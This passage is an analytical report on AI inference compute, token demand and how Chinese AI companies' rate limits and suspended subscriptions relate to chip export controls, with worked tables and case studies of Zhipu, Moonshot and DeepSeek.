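|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
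| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because its token budget grew little, whereas HealthBench scores barely improved with over 600 times as many tokens. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because on most benchmarks a task counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. This is of limited use to someone who can't tell which submission is correct.

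AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the benefit of extra compute by the length of task a model can handle. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time, from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. Each doubling in length therefore took nearly three times as many tokens.

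Longer tasks need more tokens even when a model works efficiently. For each of 289 tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that token use rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more tokens on the same task. The difference matters for judging a chip shortage because an agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as long gets as much done per token as before, while one that uses them to do the same job slightly better gets much less done per token.

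### The same chips, fewer tasks

Suppose a fleet of chips generates 1 million output tokens per second, or 86.4 billion a day. The fleet can do 86.4 million tasks a day if each takes 1,000 output tokens, but only 1.73 million if each takes 50,000.

Now suppose people want 20 million tasks a day and export controls take away half the fleet.

| Output tokens per task | Tasks done by the full fleet | Tasks done by half the fleet | Daily loss |
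|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 million | 20 million | None |
| 50,000 | 1.73 million | 0.86 million | 0.86 million |

With short answers, half the fleet could do 43.2 million tasks, so users would not notice the missing chips. Long answers use up that spare capacity, so losing half the chips would halve the number of tasks completed. Longer tasks can therefore amplify the effect of the controls.

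Like shared efficiency gains, longer tasks don't change the ratio between two countries if they affect both equally.

### The separate cost of long inputs

An agent's model receives the whole history of the task again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps, and at each one receives 2,000 new tokens from its tools and writes 1,000, the history ends up 150,000 tokens long, but the model receives about 3.8 million input tokens in total. With 100 steps, the total would be about 15 million, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

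The next table converts such tasks into chip time using the rates from the H100 test of DeepSeek's model, which were 6,540 input tokens and 2,790 output tokens per second.

| Task | Input to process | Output | Time on one H100 | Compared with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 seconds | 1 |
| Long reasoning | 8,000 | 50,000 | 19 seconds | 12 times |
| Agent, with caching | 100,000 | 50,000 | 33 seconds | 21 times |
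| Agent, without caching | 3.8 million | 50,000 | 595 seconds | about 380 times |

Increasing the output from 1,000 tokens to 50,000 multiplies chip time by 12 rather than 50, because the input stays the same. For agents, chip time depends mostly on whether the provider keeps the KV cache between steps. All the figures for longer tasks are probably too low, because the test used short inputs.

Token counts alone can therefore exaggerate the extra computation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 coding problems. On average, an agent used 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding conversation and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Most of the difference was input, and cached tokens count the same as new ones in these ratios. Cached input was still the largest item on the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though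 each cached token was cheap.

### How fast demand is growing

Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said agents such as the popular open-source program OpenClaw need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Zhipu had recently raised its prices and blamed heavier use, so Zhang had a reason to stress the cost. But the range is plausible given the figures above, and the analyst Poe Zhao told The Wire China that agents can raise the cost of serving each user by a factor of 10 to 100.

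Caixin (2026) reported at the end of March that token use at Infinigence AI, another Chinese company, had doubled every two weeks since late January. That is roughly a 20-fold increase in two months, a rate that cannot continue for long.

Epoch AI estimated that demand grows tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens Google processes and a worldwide estimate by the newsletter Exponential View. Neither figure separates large models from small ones or shows how the length of requests has changed. Price changes also affected usage. Both figures count tokens that providers served. Output can grow tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold only if providers had idle chips, moved users to smaller models or found ways to serve them with less compute. The comparison is therefore good evidence of rising use but weaker evidence of unmet demand.

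Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce about 6 billion per second. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand would overtake capacity in between five months and just over three years.

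Capacity for agents may be growing faster than 3.4-fold. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. China may not have shared fully in this growth, because it can't legally import the newest Nvidia systems.

Daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to official Chinese figures quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). By March 2026 it was over 140 trillion. The last increase amounts to nearly fourfold annual growth, far slower than before. Either demand was growing more slowly or providers had run short of chips.

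### Inference during deployment and during training

Extra inference can make a copied model less or more valuable to a country that is short of chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment, which a provider uses to answer each user's request, from inference during training, which a lab uses to improve its next model.

If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to perform at its best, the same chips can apply it to only 1 per cent as many tasks. Anyone who steals the model's weights, or downloads them if they are open, avoids the cost of training but still needs enough chips to run it. Open and stolen models would then be worth less to anyone who wanted to use them widely.

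Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, includes a simple formula for comparing the compute used to train a model with the compute used to run it. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and inference compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of answers times the tokens per answer. By this formula, running a model uses more compute than training it once the model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches that point after 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, but after only 200 million answers of 50,000 tokens. The true numbers of answers are about three times higher, because training needs roughly three times as much arithmetic per token.

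Inference during training has the opposite effect and would make open and stolen models more valuable to a country with few chips. A lab can let a model reason at length, keep the best answers and train a new model to produce them directly. The new model's parameters then store the improvement, so anyone who copies them gets it without running the long reasoning each time.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind repeatedly trained its network to predict the moves the program chose after a long search. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it, so training had captured only part of the benefit of search. Ord wrote in October 2025 that AI labs had not yet been seen to use this cycle successfully with language models.

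Ord also expects chip export controls to become less effective as inference at deployment grows, because many scattered suppliers can provide it. This challenges the idea that longer tasks strengthen the controls. But Ord's argument concerns how easily a buyer can find chips, and longer tasks also increase the number of chips the buyer needs. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips the scattered suppliers have.

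### Why the extra cost may shrink

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of the decline comes from cheaper tokens, and newer models can also need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens to solve a task on four of six benchmarks, but found no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models improved more consistently by solving tasks that older ones couldn't, and people who want those tasks done will use more tokens.

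Many agents also waste tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than OpenAI's GPT-5 and had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. On problems that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. When the same model tried a problem several times, its most expensive attempts were no more accurate than its moderately priced ones. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that users can greatly reduce token use on some coding tasks by describing the task carefully. A Chinese lab that reduced this waste could serve more people without new chips.

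Developers can also train small models to reason. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's output, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. A small model uses less compute per token, but it may still write as many tokens as a large one.

Most people also don't need the heaviest settings. The HealthBench results suggest that extra reasoning adds little to many medical answers, and a provider can reserve long reasoning for harder questions. But heavy users can need far more compute. OpenClaw's creator was billed $1.3 million for running 100 coding agents in one month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The article puts the cost after optimisation at $300,000, which is still $3,000 per agent.

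### When longer tasks amplify a shortage

A small share of heavy users can be enough to cause a shortage. If 5 per cent of the 20 million daily tasks need 50,000 output tokens each and the rest need 1,000, the average is 3,450. The fleet that generates 86.4 billion output tokens a day could do 25 million such tasks, which is more than people want, but half the fleet could do only 12.5 million. With half the fleet, a provider that served all 19 million light tasks first, such as ordinary chat, would have to turn away just over half of the 1 million heavy ones, such as requests to coding agents.

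In this example, controls that remove half the chips create a new shortage only if the average task needs between 2,160 and 4,320 output tokens. Below that range, the remaining chips can meet all the demand. Above it, there would be a shortage even without the controls, though the controls would make it worse. At 50,000 tokens per task, even the full fleet could meet less than 9 per cent of demand, so export controls would cause only part of the shortage.

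Amplification also matters little to someone with only a few important tasks. Ord notes that such a user can spend 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on each one. If China's chips produced 2 billion output tokens per second, 10,000 tasks a day at 50 million tokens each would use about 0.3 per cent of that capacity. A shortage that closes a coding service to the public might therefore have no effect on the military and intelligence work that BIS set out to restrict in 2022.

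## Reading rate limits and suspended subscriptions

At least nine Chinese companies reportedly limited access to their AI services between 2024 and 2026 because they lacked computing power, and four of them turned away customers who wanted to pay. American companies also limited use, but mostly by reducing what a subscriber could do for a fixed fee. Limits like these show that demand exceeded a company's capacity at the price it charged, but not by how much or whether export controls were the reason.

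### The first cases, 2024 and 2025

The first reports date from June 2024. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) relayed an account by The Information that the video platform Kuaishou had limited how many people could try Kling, its video generator, which was still in testing. According to the same account, Moonshot was warning users of its chatbot that computing power might run short at peak hours, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had told business customers with heavy needs to wait in line. None of the five companies confirmed this, and ByteDance said it would not comment on "market rumors". But Alibaba had warned publicly in November 2023, when it dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business, that the US controls could harm its ability to serve customers.

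Few people used reasoning models or agents in mid-2024, so longer tasks can't explain these early limits. The reports also seem to conflict with Miller's observation, about six months later, that AI chips were cheap to rent in China. Both could be true if the spare chips were too scattered or too weak for a large service. In that case, one could infer little about the country's total stock of chips from a queue at one company.

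DeepSeek's case is better documented. In early February 2025, a few weeks after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. According to The Japan Times (2025), DeepSeek cited a capacity shortage. It let customers add credit again after nearly three weeks, but warned that its servers would still be stretched during the day.

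DeepSeek's whole service needed only about 2,200 H800s at its peak on one day in late February. That is a tiny share of China's chips, so DeepSeek's shortage doesn't necessarily mean the country had one. But if DeepSeek could easily have rented a few thousand more good chips, it would have had little reason to refuse payment for three weeks, unless it preferred to keep its other chips for research.

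### January to April 2026

Zhipu sells programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. In January 2026 it limited new sign-ups to 20 per cent of their existing level and promised to crack down on "malicious" use, according to 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China's Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*. The article also reported that existing users were having performance problems. LongPort reported that the cap took effect at 10 a.m. on 23 January, with a new quota every morning. Existing subscriptions still renewed automatically, and Zhipu did not say when the cap would end.

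Zhipu then released a new model, GLM-5, on 12 February, and demand soon exceeded the company's capacity. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues, delays and stuttering output. Zhipu had already expanded its clusters of Chinese-made chips several times but was still limiting sales. Four days after the release, it was publicly asking other companies to supply computing power.

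Moonshot ran short of capacity less publicly after it launched Kimi K2.5 early in the year. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the tokens per minute available through its API soon became tight. Some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. If the report is right, offers this large are unusually good evidence of unmet demand.

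By April the limits had spread to China's largest technology companies. Caixin reported that Alibaba's cloud business had stopped selling its basic coding package, leaving only a premium one that often sold out. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance imposed periodic quotas on heavy users of their cloud services. ByteDance had also switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. API services at MiniMax, another start-up, were overloaded or suspended.

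Some of these cases are stronger evidence of a chip shortage than others. Cloud companies everywhere set quotas for heavy users, so the quotas at Tencent and Baidu could be close to normal practice. Caixin also listed a DeepSeek outage of nearly 12 hours in late March, but software faults can cause outages even at companies with plenty of chips. Alibaba's decision to stop selling a product is harder to attribute to other causes. Alibaba also has far more money than the start-ups, so a lack of capital probably didn't cause its shortage.

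### July to November 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and stopped selling new subscriptions on the evening of 19 July. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a statement that Shen quoted. It promised to add capacity as fast as it could and to reopen subscriptions in batches.

The pause applied only to new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026), so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* noted that Moonshot had not announced a halt to any other way of using K3. The next day Moonshot told the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose article appeared in 虎嗅网's *Kimi K3爆火，GPU先扛不住了* (2026), that existing subscriptions would keep renewing. Gradually, subscribers would be able to upgrade,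 and people who had turned off automatic renewal would be able to turn it back on. Moonshot had no date for selling the new plans.

Moonshot had trouble again in October, when it launched K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) reported that the company apologised on 26 October for rate limits and for using up subscribers' quotas unnecessarily. It restored 25 per cent of every subscriber's monthly quota, equal to a week's use. It also changed its settings so the model would write shorter outputs and hand fewer subtasks to other agents. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026) quoted Moonshot as saying that the fault was its own and it should have fixed the problem sooner.

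This episode is weaker evidence of a chip shortage. A model that wastes tokens will exhaust its users' quotas however many chips the company has, and a company desperately short of capacity probably wouldn't give all its subscribers another week's use. But shorter outputs and fewer agents also save computing power, so Moonshot had a reason to make the change whether or not it was short of chips.

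In November DeepSeek began limiting free use of its app and website. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reported that some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours and saw a message attributing it to busy servers. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped people from continuing long conversations after a week of inactivity, or in some cases three days. It did not announce the limits or say whether it would lift them.

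DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive, since companies often make a free service worse before they start selling a better one. DeepSeek had no paid plan for consumers, but a developer had found code on its website for managing quotas, along with a reference to a "coding plan".

### American limits over the same period

American companies have rationed access too. OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023, when use exceeded its capacity after a developer conference, and reopened about a month later. The pause closely resembles Moonshot's, although no export controls applied to OpenAI.

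Anthropic set weekly limits for its subscribers in August 2025. It expected them to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers and said that some people were running its coding tool, Claude Code, around the clock. According to Caixin, the head of Claude Code announced on 4 April 2026 that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party tools such as OpenClaw. These tools managed their stored text inefficiently and used so many tokens that Anthropic lost money serving them for a fixed fee.

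The table sets the clearest cases from both countries side by side.

| Start | Company | Who was affected | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | New paying subscribers | About a month |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | API customers who needed more credit | Nearly three weeks |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | The heaviest subscribers | No end date |
| January 2026 | Zhipu | Most new coding subscribers | At least three weeks |
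| April 2026 | Alibaba | Buyers of the basic coding package | No end date reported |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Subscribers using third-party tools | No end date |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | New consumer subscribers | No end date given at the time |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek | Heavy free users | No end date |

The Chinese cases look more frequent. They were reported in at least six of the first eleven months of 2026 and include most of the country's best-known AI developers. News coverage probably exaggerates the difference, because the export controls make any Chinese shortage international news, while a tighter quota at an American company may interest only its customers. A company can also avoid visible rationing by never offering its most expensive model to the public.

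It is harder to say whether the Chinese limits lasted longer, because companies announce the start of a limit more often than its end. DeepSeek's suspension in 2025 was shorter than OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic's limits had no end date, but they changed what a subscription included, and customers who wanted more could pay for it.

The clearest difference is that the Chinese companies' limits were more severe. From 2024 to 2026 they repeatedly turned away new paying customers, whereas Anthropic kept selling subscriptions and restricted the heaviest use. This supports Heim's argument only moderately, because Anthropic and the Chinese companies were both responding to the strain that coding agents were putting on their services in April 2026. Chinese companies would therefore probably have needed some limits even with unrestricted access to chips.

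### How to diagnose a case

An analyst can learn more from a single case by asking five questions about it.

1. Did the limit follow a new release, and did it outlast the excitement? A limit that begins within days of a launch and ends within weeks points to a surge. One that begins between launches, or continues through several of them, points to a lasting shortage.
2. Who lost access? Free users bring in no direct revenue, so a company may limit them to save money or to sell them a subscription. A company that refuses paying customers gives up income, which it would normally do only if it couldn't serve them.
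3. Did the company raise its price? If people still queue after a rise, the shortage is more serious than a queue for something underpriced.
4. Did output slow down for the people who still had access? If so, the provider may be using larger batches to fit more people in. The useful comparison is between busy and quiet hours, or between two companies running the same model, because a large model is slow even on an idle fleet.
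5. How quickly did the company add capacity? If it reopened because it had installed more chips, it could get them. If it reopened because people lost interest, its supply may be as tight as before.

The last question matters because a surge can end by itself. Suppose a service can handle 100,000 users at once and a launch attracts 200,000. If the number falls by a quarter each week, it drops to about 84,000 after three weeks, and the company can reopen without new chips. If it stays at 200,000, the company must double its fleet or make it twice as efficient. In either case, the company might announce that it had reopened after "adding capacity", so outsiders could not tell from the announcement which had happened.

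### Kimi K3

Moonshot paused new consumer subscriptions three days after a launch. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reprints the full statement, in which the company blamed a surge in requests that over 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were approaching the limit of its clusters. The timing also suggests a launch surge, but Moonshot had been short of API capacity after K2.5, about five months earlier, and it limited subscribers again three months after the pause.

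Moonshot closed new subscriptions on 19 July, two days after Kimi recorded its largest one-day rise in annualised revenue. It gave up income from people who were ready to pay, when interest was at its height. Moonshot put existing subscribers first, perhaps because it feared losing them to slow service.

It is less certain how much price contributed to the demand. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) called K3's pricing aggressive, which suggests that some people signed up because it was cheap. Yet the testing company Artificial Analysis, cited by 虎嗅网, found that K3 cost about $0.94 per task on average, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures are for API use, but the pause affected subscriptions, for which heavy users pay no more than light ones.

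Moonshot paused new subscriptions and decided to sell coding separately from its general membership to spread computing power more evenly, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. This suggests that a small number of heavy coding users caused much of the strain. Moonshot did not announce a price rise with the pause, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people it turned away would have paid a higher price.

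Slow output is also ambiguous. Shen reported that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Overloaded servers would slow K3's output, but so would the model's size. An analyst could separate the two by comparing K3's speed on Moonshot's servers with its speed elsewhere. That became possible on 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

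The size of the weights also kept Moonshot from expanding in small steps. They take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill about two servers with eight standard H20s each before any user's text is stored, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked chips. A chip industry source told Jiemian that independent developers either rent computing power from cloud companies, which have little to spare, or build their own clusters, which takes much longer.

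Most likely, a launch surge hit a service with little spare capacity. There is strong evidence for the surge but weaker evidence for a longer shortage, because each of Moonshot's known shortages followed a new model in 2026, and a company that buys just enough chips for ordinary demand would run short at every successful launch.

### Zhipu

Zhipu's shortage looks more lasting. The cap began about a month after the company released GLM-4.7, when a surge in demand from a launch would usually have begun to fade. It was still limiting sales when GLM-5 arrived in February. On 13 April, 80 days after the cap began, Zhipu refunded coding subscribers, according to Caixin. The shortage might have eased by then, but the refunds suggest that some customers had not received the service they paid for.

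Zhipu turned away most new subscribers and still could not provide smooth service to existing ones. Moonshot, by contrast, said in July that its existing subscribers were unaffected.

Zhipu also raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30 per cent on 12 February, according to *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026). The queues continued, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage than it would normally be, because Zhipu released a better model, GLM-5, on the same day. The new model may have attracted more people than the higher price put off.

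Slow output is better evidence of overload in Zhipu's case than in Moonshot's. Zhipu attributed the queues, delays and stuttering to more simultaneous use than its systems could handle. The problems also appeared soon after a surge in traffic, as they would if its systems were overloaded.

Zhipu expanded capacity several times within days but still didn't have enough, and then appealed for outside help. Liu and Osawa, in *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, cite three people with direct knowledge who said the company was considering designing its own chip because demand and export controls had made computing power a growing constraint. Designing a chip takes years, so a company is unlikely to do it to get through a launch, but it might do it to cut costs, as Google did without facing export controls.

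Four of the five answers therefore point to a lasting shortage, and only the effect of the price rise is unclear. Zhipu still followed GLM-5 in June with GLM-5.2, which spread quickly around the world, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Zhipu released these two strong models within five months while turning away subscribers, which fits Heim's argument well, though the models might have come sooner, or been better, if it had had more chips.

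### Why a limit does not give the size of the shortfall

Zhipu's cap applied to new sign-ups, and most use of a company's service may come from existing users, so the cap doesn't show that the company had only a fifth of the computing power it needed.

Suppose a company has 500,000 subscribers and gains 10,000 a day, then caps new sign-ups at 2,000 a day. After 30 days it has 560,000 subscribers, 30 per cent fewer than the 800,000 it would have had without the cap. If it had started with 2 million subscribers, the same cap would leave it with only about 10 per cent fewer. This assumes that nobody cancels and that demand for new subscriptions stays constant. Zhipu's real shortfall could be larger or smaller than either figure, depending on how much each subscriber uses.

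Moonshot's pause is even weaker evidence of the size of the shortfall. The company said that demand was close to the limit of its capacity, so it may still have been able to serve all its existing subscribers. The shortfall consisted of people who had not yet subscribed, and Moonshot did not say how many there were.

Adding up several companies' waiting lists would also give the wrong total, because a programmer who can't buy Zhipu's plan may try Alibaba's and then Moonshot's, and be counted three times. Other shortages go unreported, because a company can shorten its answers or switch users to a smaller model without telling them. The most useful figure would be the volume of paid requests each company refused per day, in tokens, but none of these companies reported it when announcing its limits.

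After 27 July, people whom Moonshot turned away could look for K3 at other companies, so the number of people Moonshot refused overstates the number who had to go without it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes those companies' computing power as a possible competitive advantage for Moonshot.

### Why a limit does not give the cause

Rationing and frequent service problems show that a service is strained, but a company can run out of capacity because it can't buy chips, can't afford them or didn't expect to need them. Supporters of the controls often treat rationing as proof that the controls work. In an article arguing for tighter controls, for example, the Asia Society presented Zhipu's cap and DeepSeek's frequent service problems as evidence of critical shortages.

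Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve the surge, but that the main reason for the pause was probably that it had not fully anticipated K3's popularity. That fits Moonshot's own account. The controls could still have prolonged the shortage, since a company with easy access to chips can correct a bad forecast faster.

The companies' statements are not conclusive either. Moonshot's July announcement did not mention export controls, but a company apologising to its customers has little reason to discuss American policy. Companies can also gain sympathy and perhaps state support by blaming the controls, or attract investors by blaming their own popularity.

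Zhipu's case is somewhat better evidence because the company raised money by listing its shares in Hong Kong in the same month that it capped sign-ups, yet it was still short of chips in February and possibly in April. A lack of money was probably not its only problem, though new funds take time to turn into working chips, and customer demand was growing throughout.

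## Reading token volumes and low prices

Chinese AI services processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, and Chinese developers charge much less per token than the leading American ones. Both facts are compatible with a chip shortage severe enough to close sign-ups, because a company can sell a huge number of cheap tokens and still turn customers away. Token counts also leave out most of what determines how many chips a country needs. Prices are better evidence, mainly because they rose in 2026 while use was growing quickly.

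### The counts in one unit

Gordon's *火热的IPO、AI智能体热潮,以及“词元* (2026) attributes the figure of 140 trillion tokens a day to China's National Data Administration, and TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) dates it to March. For June, 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) gives national figures of 175 trillion a day for the core use that officials monitor and 500 trillion for a broader measure of the industry. 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026) reports that the government research institute CAICT also put June's use at about 500 trillion.

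ByteDance reports that use of its Doubao models reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June, up from 120 billion in May 2024 (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). China Telecom's chairman gave a figure of over 120 trillion for the whole month of October (杨, 2026, *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*). Epoch AI cites Google's statement that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, and an Exponential View estimate that the world processes 40 quadrillion a quarter.

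| Count | Tokens per day | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| China, official, March 2026 | 140 trillion | 1.6 billion |
| China, officially monitored, June 2026 | 175 trillion | 2.0 billion |
| China, broader measure, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 5.8 billion |
| Doubao, June 2026 | 180 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| China Telecom, October 2026 | 3.9 trillion | 45 million |
| Google, spring 2026 | 104 trillion | 1.2 billion |
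| World, spring 2026 | about 430 trillion | about 5 billion |

These counts can't all cover the same things. Doubao's total is higher than the 175 trillion tokens that officials monitored nationwide in the same month, so they must have left out some of Doubao's use or counted tokens differently. China's broader figure for June is higher than the world estimate from a few months earlier. Even the official March figure would give China about a third of the world's tokens, although Chinese developers have only about a seventh of the world's computing power.

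A narrower definition can make a token count much smaller. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that models on China's public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, an average of 5.3 trillion a day. The official national count had reached 100 trillion a day by the end of that year. The public-cloud figure presumably leaves out the tokens companies use in their own apps.

The measured growth rate also depends on the definition. The official count rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 175 trillion in June, or about threefold a year. CAICT's count nearly quadrupled over the same six months, or about 15-fold a year. The slower rate could suggest that providers were running out of chips, but the faster one does not. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026) reports 5,000-fold growth since early 2024, but it appears to compare an early official figure with the broader one for June. The official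 count alone grew 1,750-fold over that period.

CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) reports a forecast for the year that averages 274 trillion tokens a day. At 500 trillion a day, China would use 92 quadrillion in the second half of the year. The forecast probably uses a narrower definition than CAICT's, so it doesn't settle which count is right.

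### What a token count leaves out

Most of the tokens in these counts are probably input. Epoch AI thinks Google's figure very likely includes both input and output. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens per second.

Many input tokens are also repeats. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that agents repeatedly read context, call tools and process the results. Token counts include every repeat, even when the provider has cached the text and does little computation for it.

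Video also makes token totals harder to interpret. 观察者网 estimates that an ordinary chat question uses about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent running for a day uses 7 million, and a 90-second episode of an AI-made drama uses 5 to 10 million. One episode adds as many tokens as 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Video comes from different models, so tests of text models are little help in estimating how many chips it needs. Google's total has the opposite problem because it includes many short search summaries that a small model could write.

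The number of chips needed to serve a given volume of tokens depends most on the size of the model. DeepSeek's published figures for one day of service give a rough conversion rate, because they cover input, cached input and output together. About 1,814 H800s processed 776 billion tokens that day, so 140 trillion a day would take about 180 times as many chips, or about 330,000. The next table scales that figure by the number of parameters each model uses per token, as an illustration.

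| Typical model | H800s for 140 trillion tokens a day | H800s for 500 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Like DeepSeek V4-Flash (13 billion) | 115,000 | 410,000 |
| Like DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion) | 330,000 | 1.2 million |
| Like Kimi K3 (104 billion) | 920,000 | 3.3 million |

An H800 counts as one H100e, and Chinese developers can use about 2.8 million H100e. Serving the token volume in the national statistics could therefore take anywhere from 4 per cent to more than 100 per cent of China's computing power. The lower figures are more likely for now, since much of the volume is light use of cheap models. On those figures, China has more chips than it needs for simple services, but not enough to serve all of that use with a model like K3.

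### Working back from demand to chips

Nick Corvino used a similar method in reverse to estimate how many chips China needs to train and serve its models. The estimate, which ChinaTalk published in April 2026, was about 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps.

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
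2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours, so training needs 128,000 H100e.
4. Serving and training together need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, newly installed, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

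The workloads themselves account for only 558,000 chips. The last step divides that figure by 20 per cent, which raises the total to about 2.8 million. Corvino chose 20 per cent after talking with others and looking at the ranges they had proposed. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million, so the close match with ChinaTalk's chip count depends on the choice of 20 per cent.

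The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes serving chips that are idle 45 per cent of the time, but Corvino then divides it by the share of chips that are working. Only the busy chips should be divided by that share. Serving keeps 237,000 H100e busy, and training averages about 34,000 over a full year. Dividing their sum by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

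The first step depends on how many tokens a chip can process. For business customers, Corvino assumed 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. He started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations used more than 1 trillion tokens a year each and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which takes about 41,000 H100e at the assumed rate. He then added other American providers and assumed that China's business use was 40 per cent of the American total, or 50,000 H100e.

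DeepSeek's fleet processed almost 18 million tokens per chip-hour, about 22 times the rate Corvino assumed. He also estimated that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, which is also much higher than his assumed rate.

One of ChinaTalk's readers objected that 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e. That figure follows from the low rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At DeepSeek's rate, the same volume needs about 330,000 H100e. The lower rate is far too low for a national count that includes input and cached text, though it might suit long answers from a large model.

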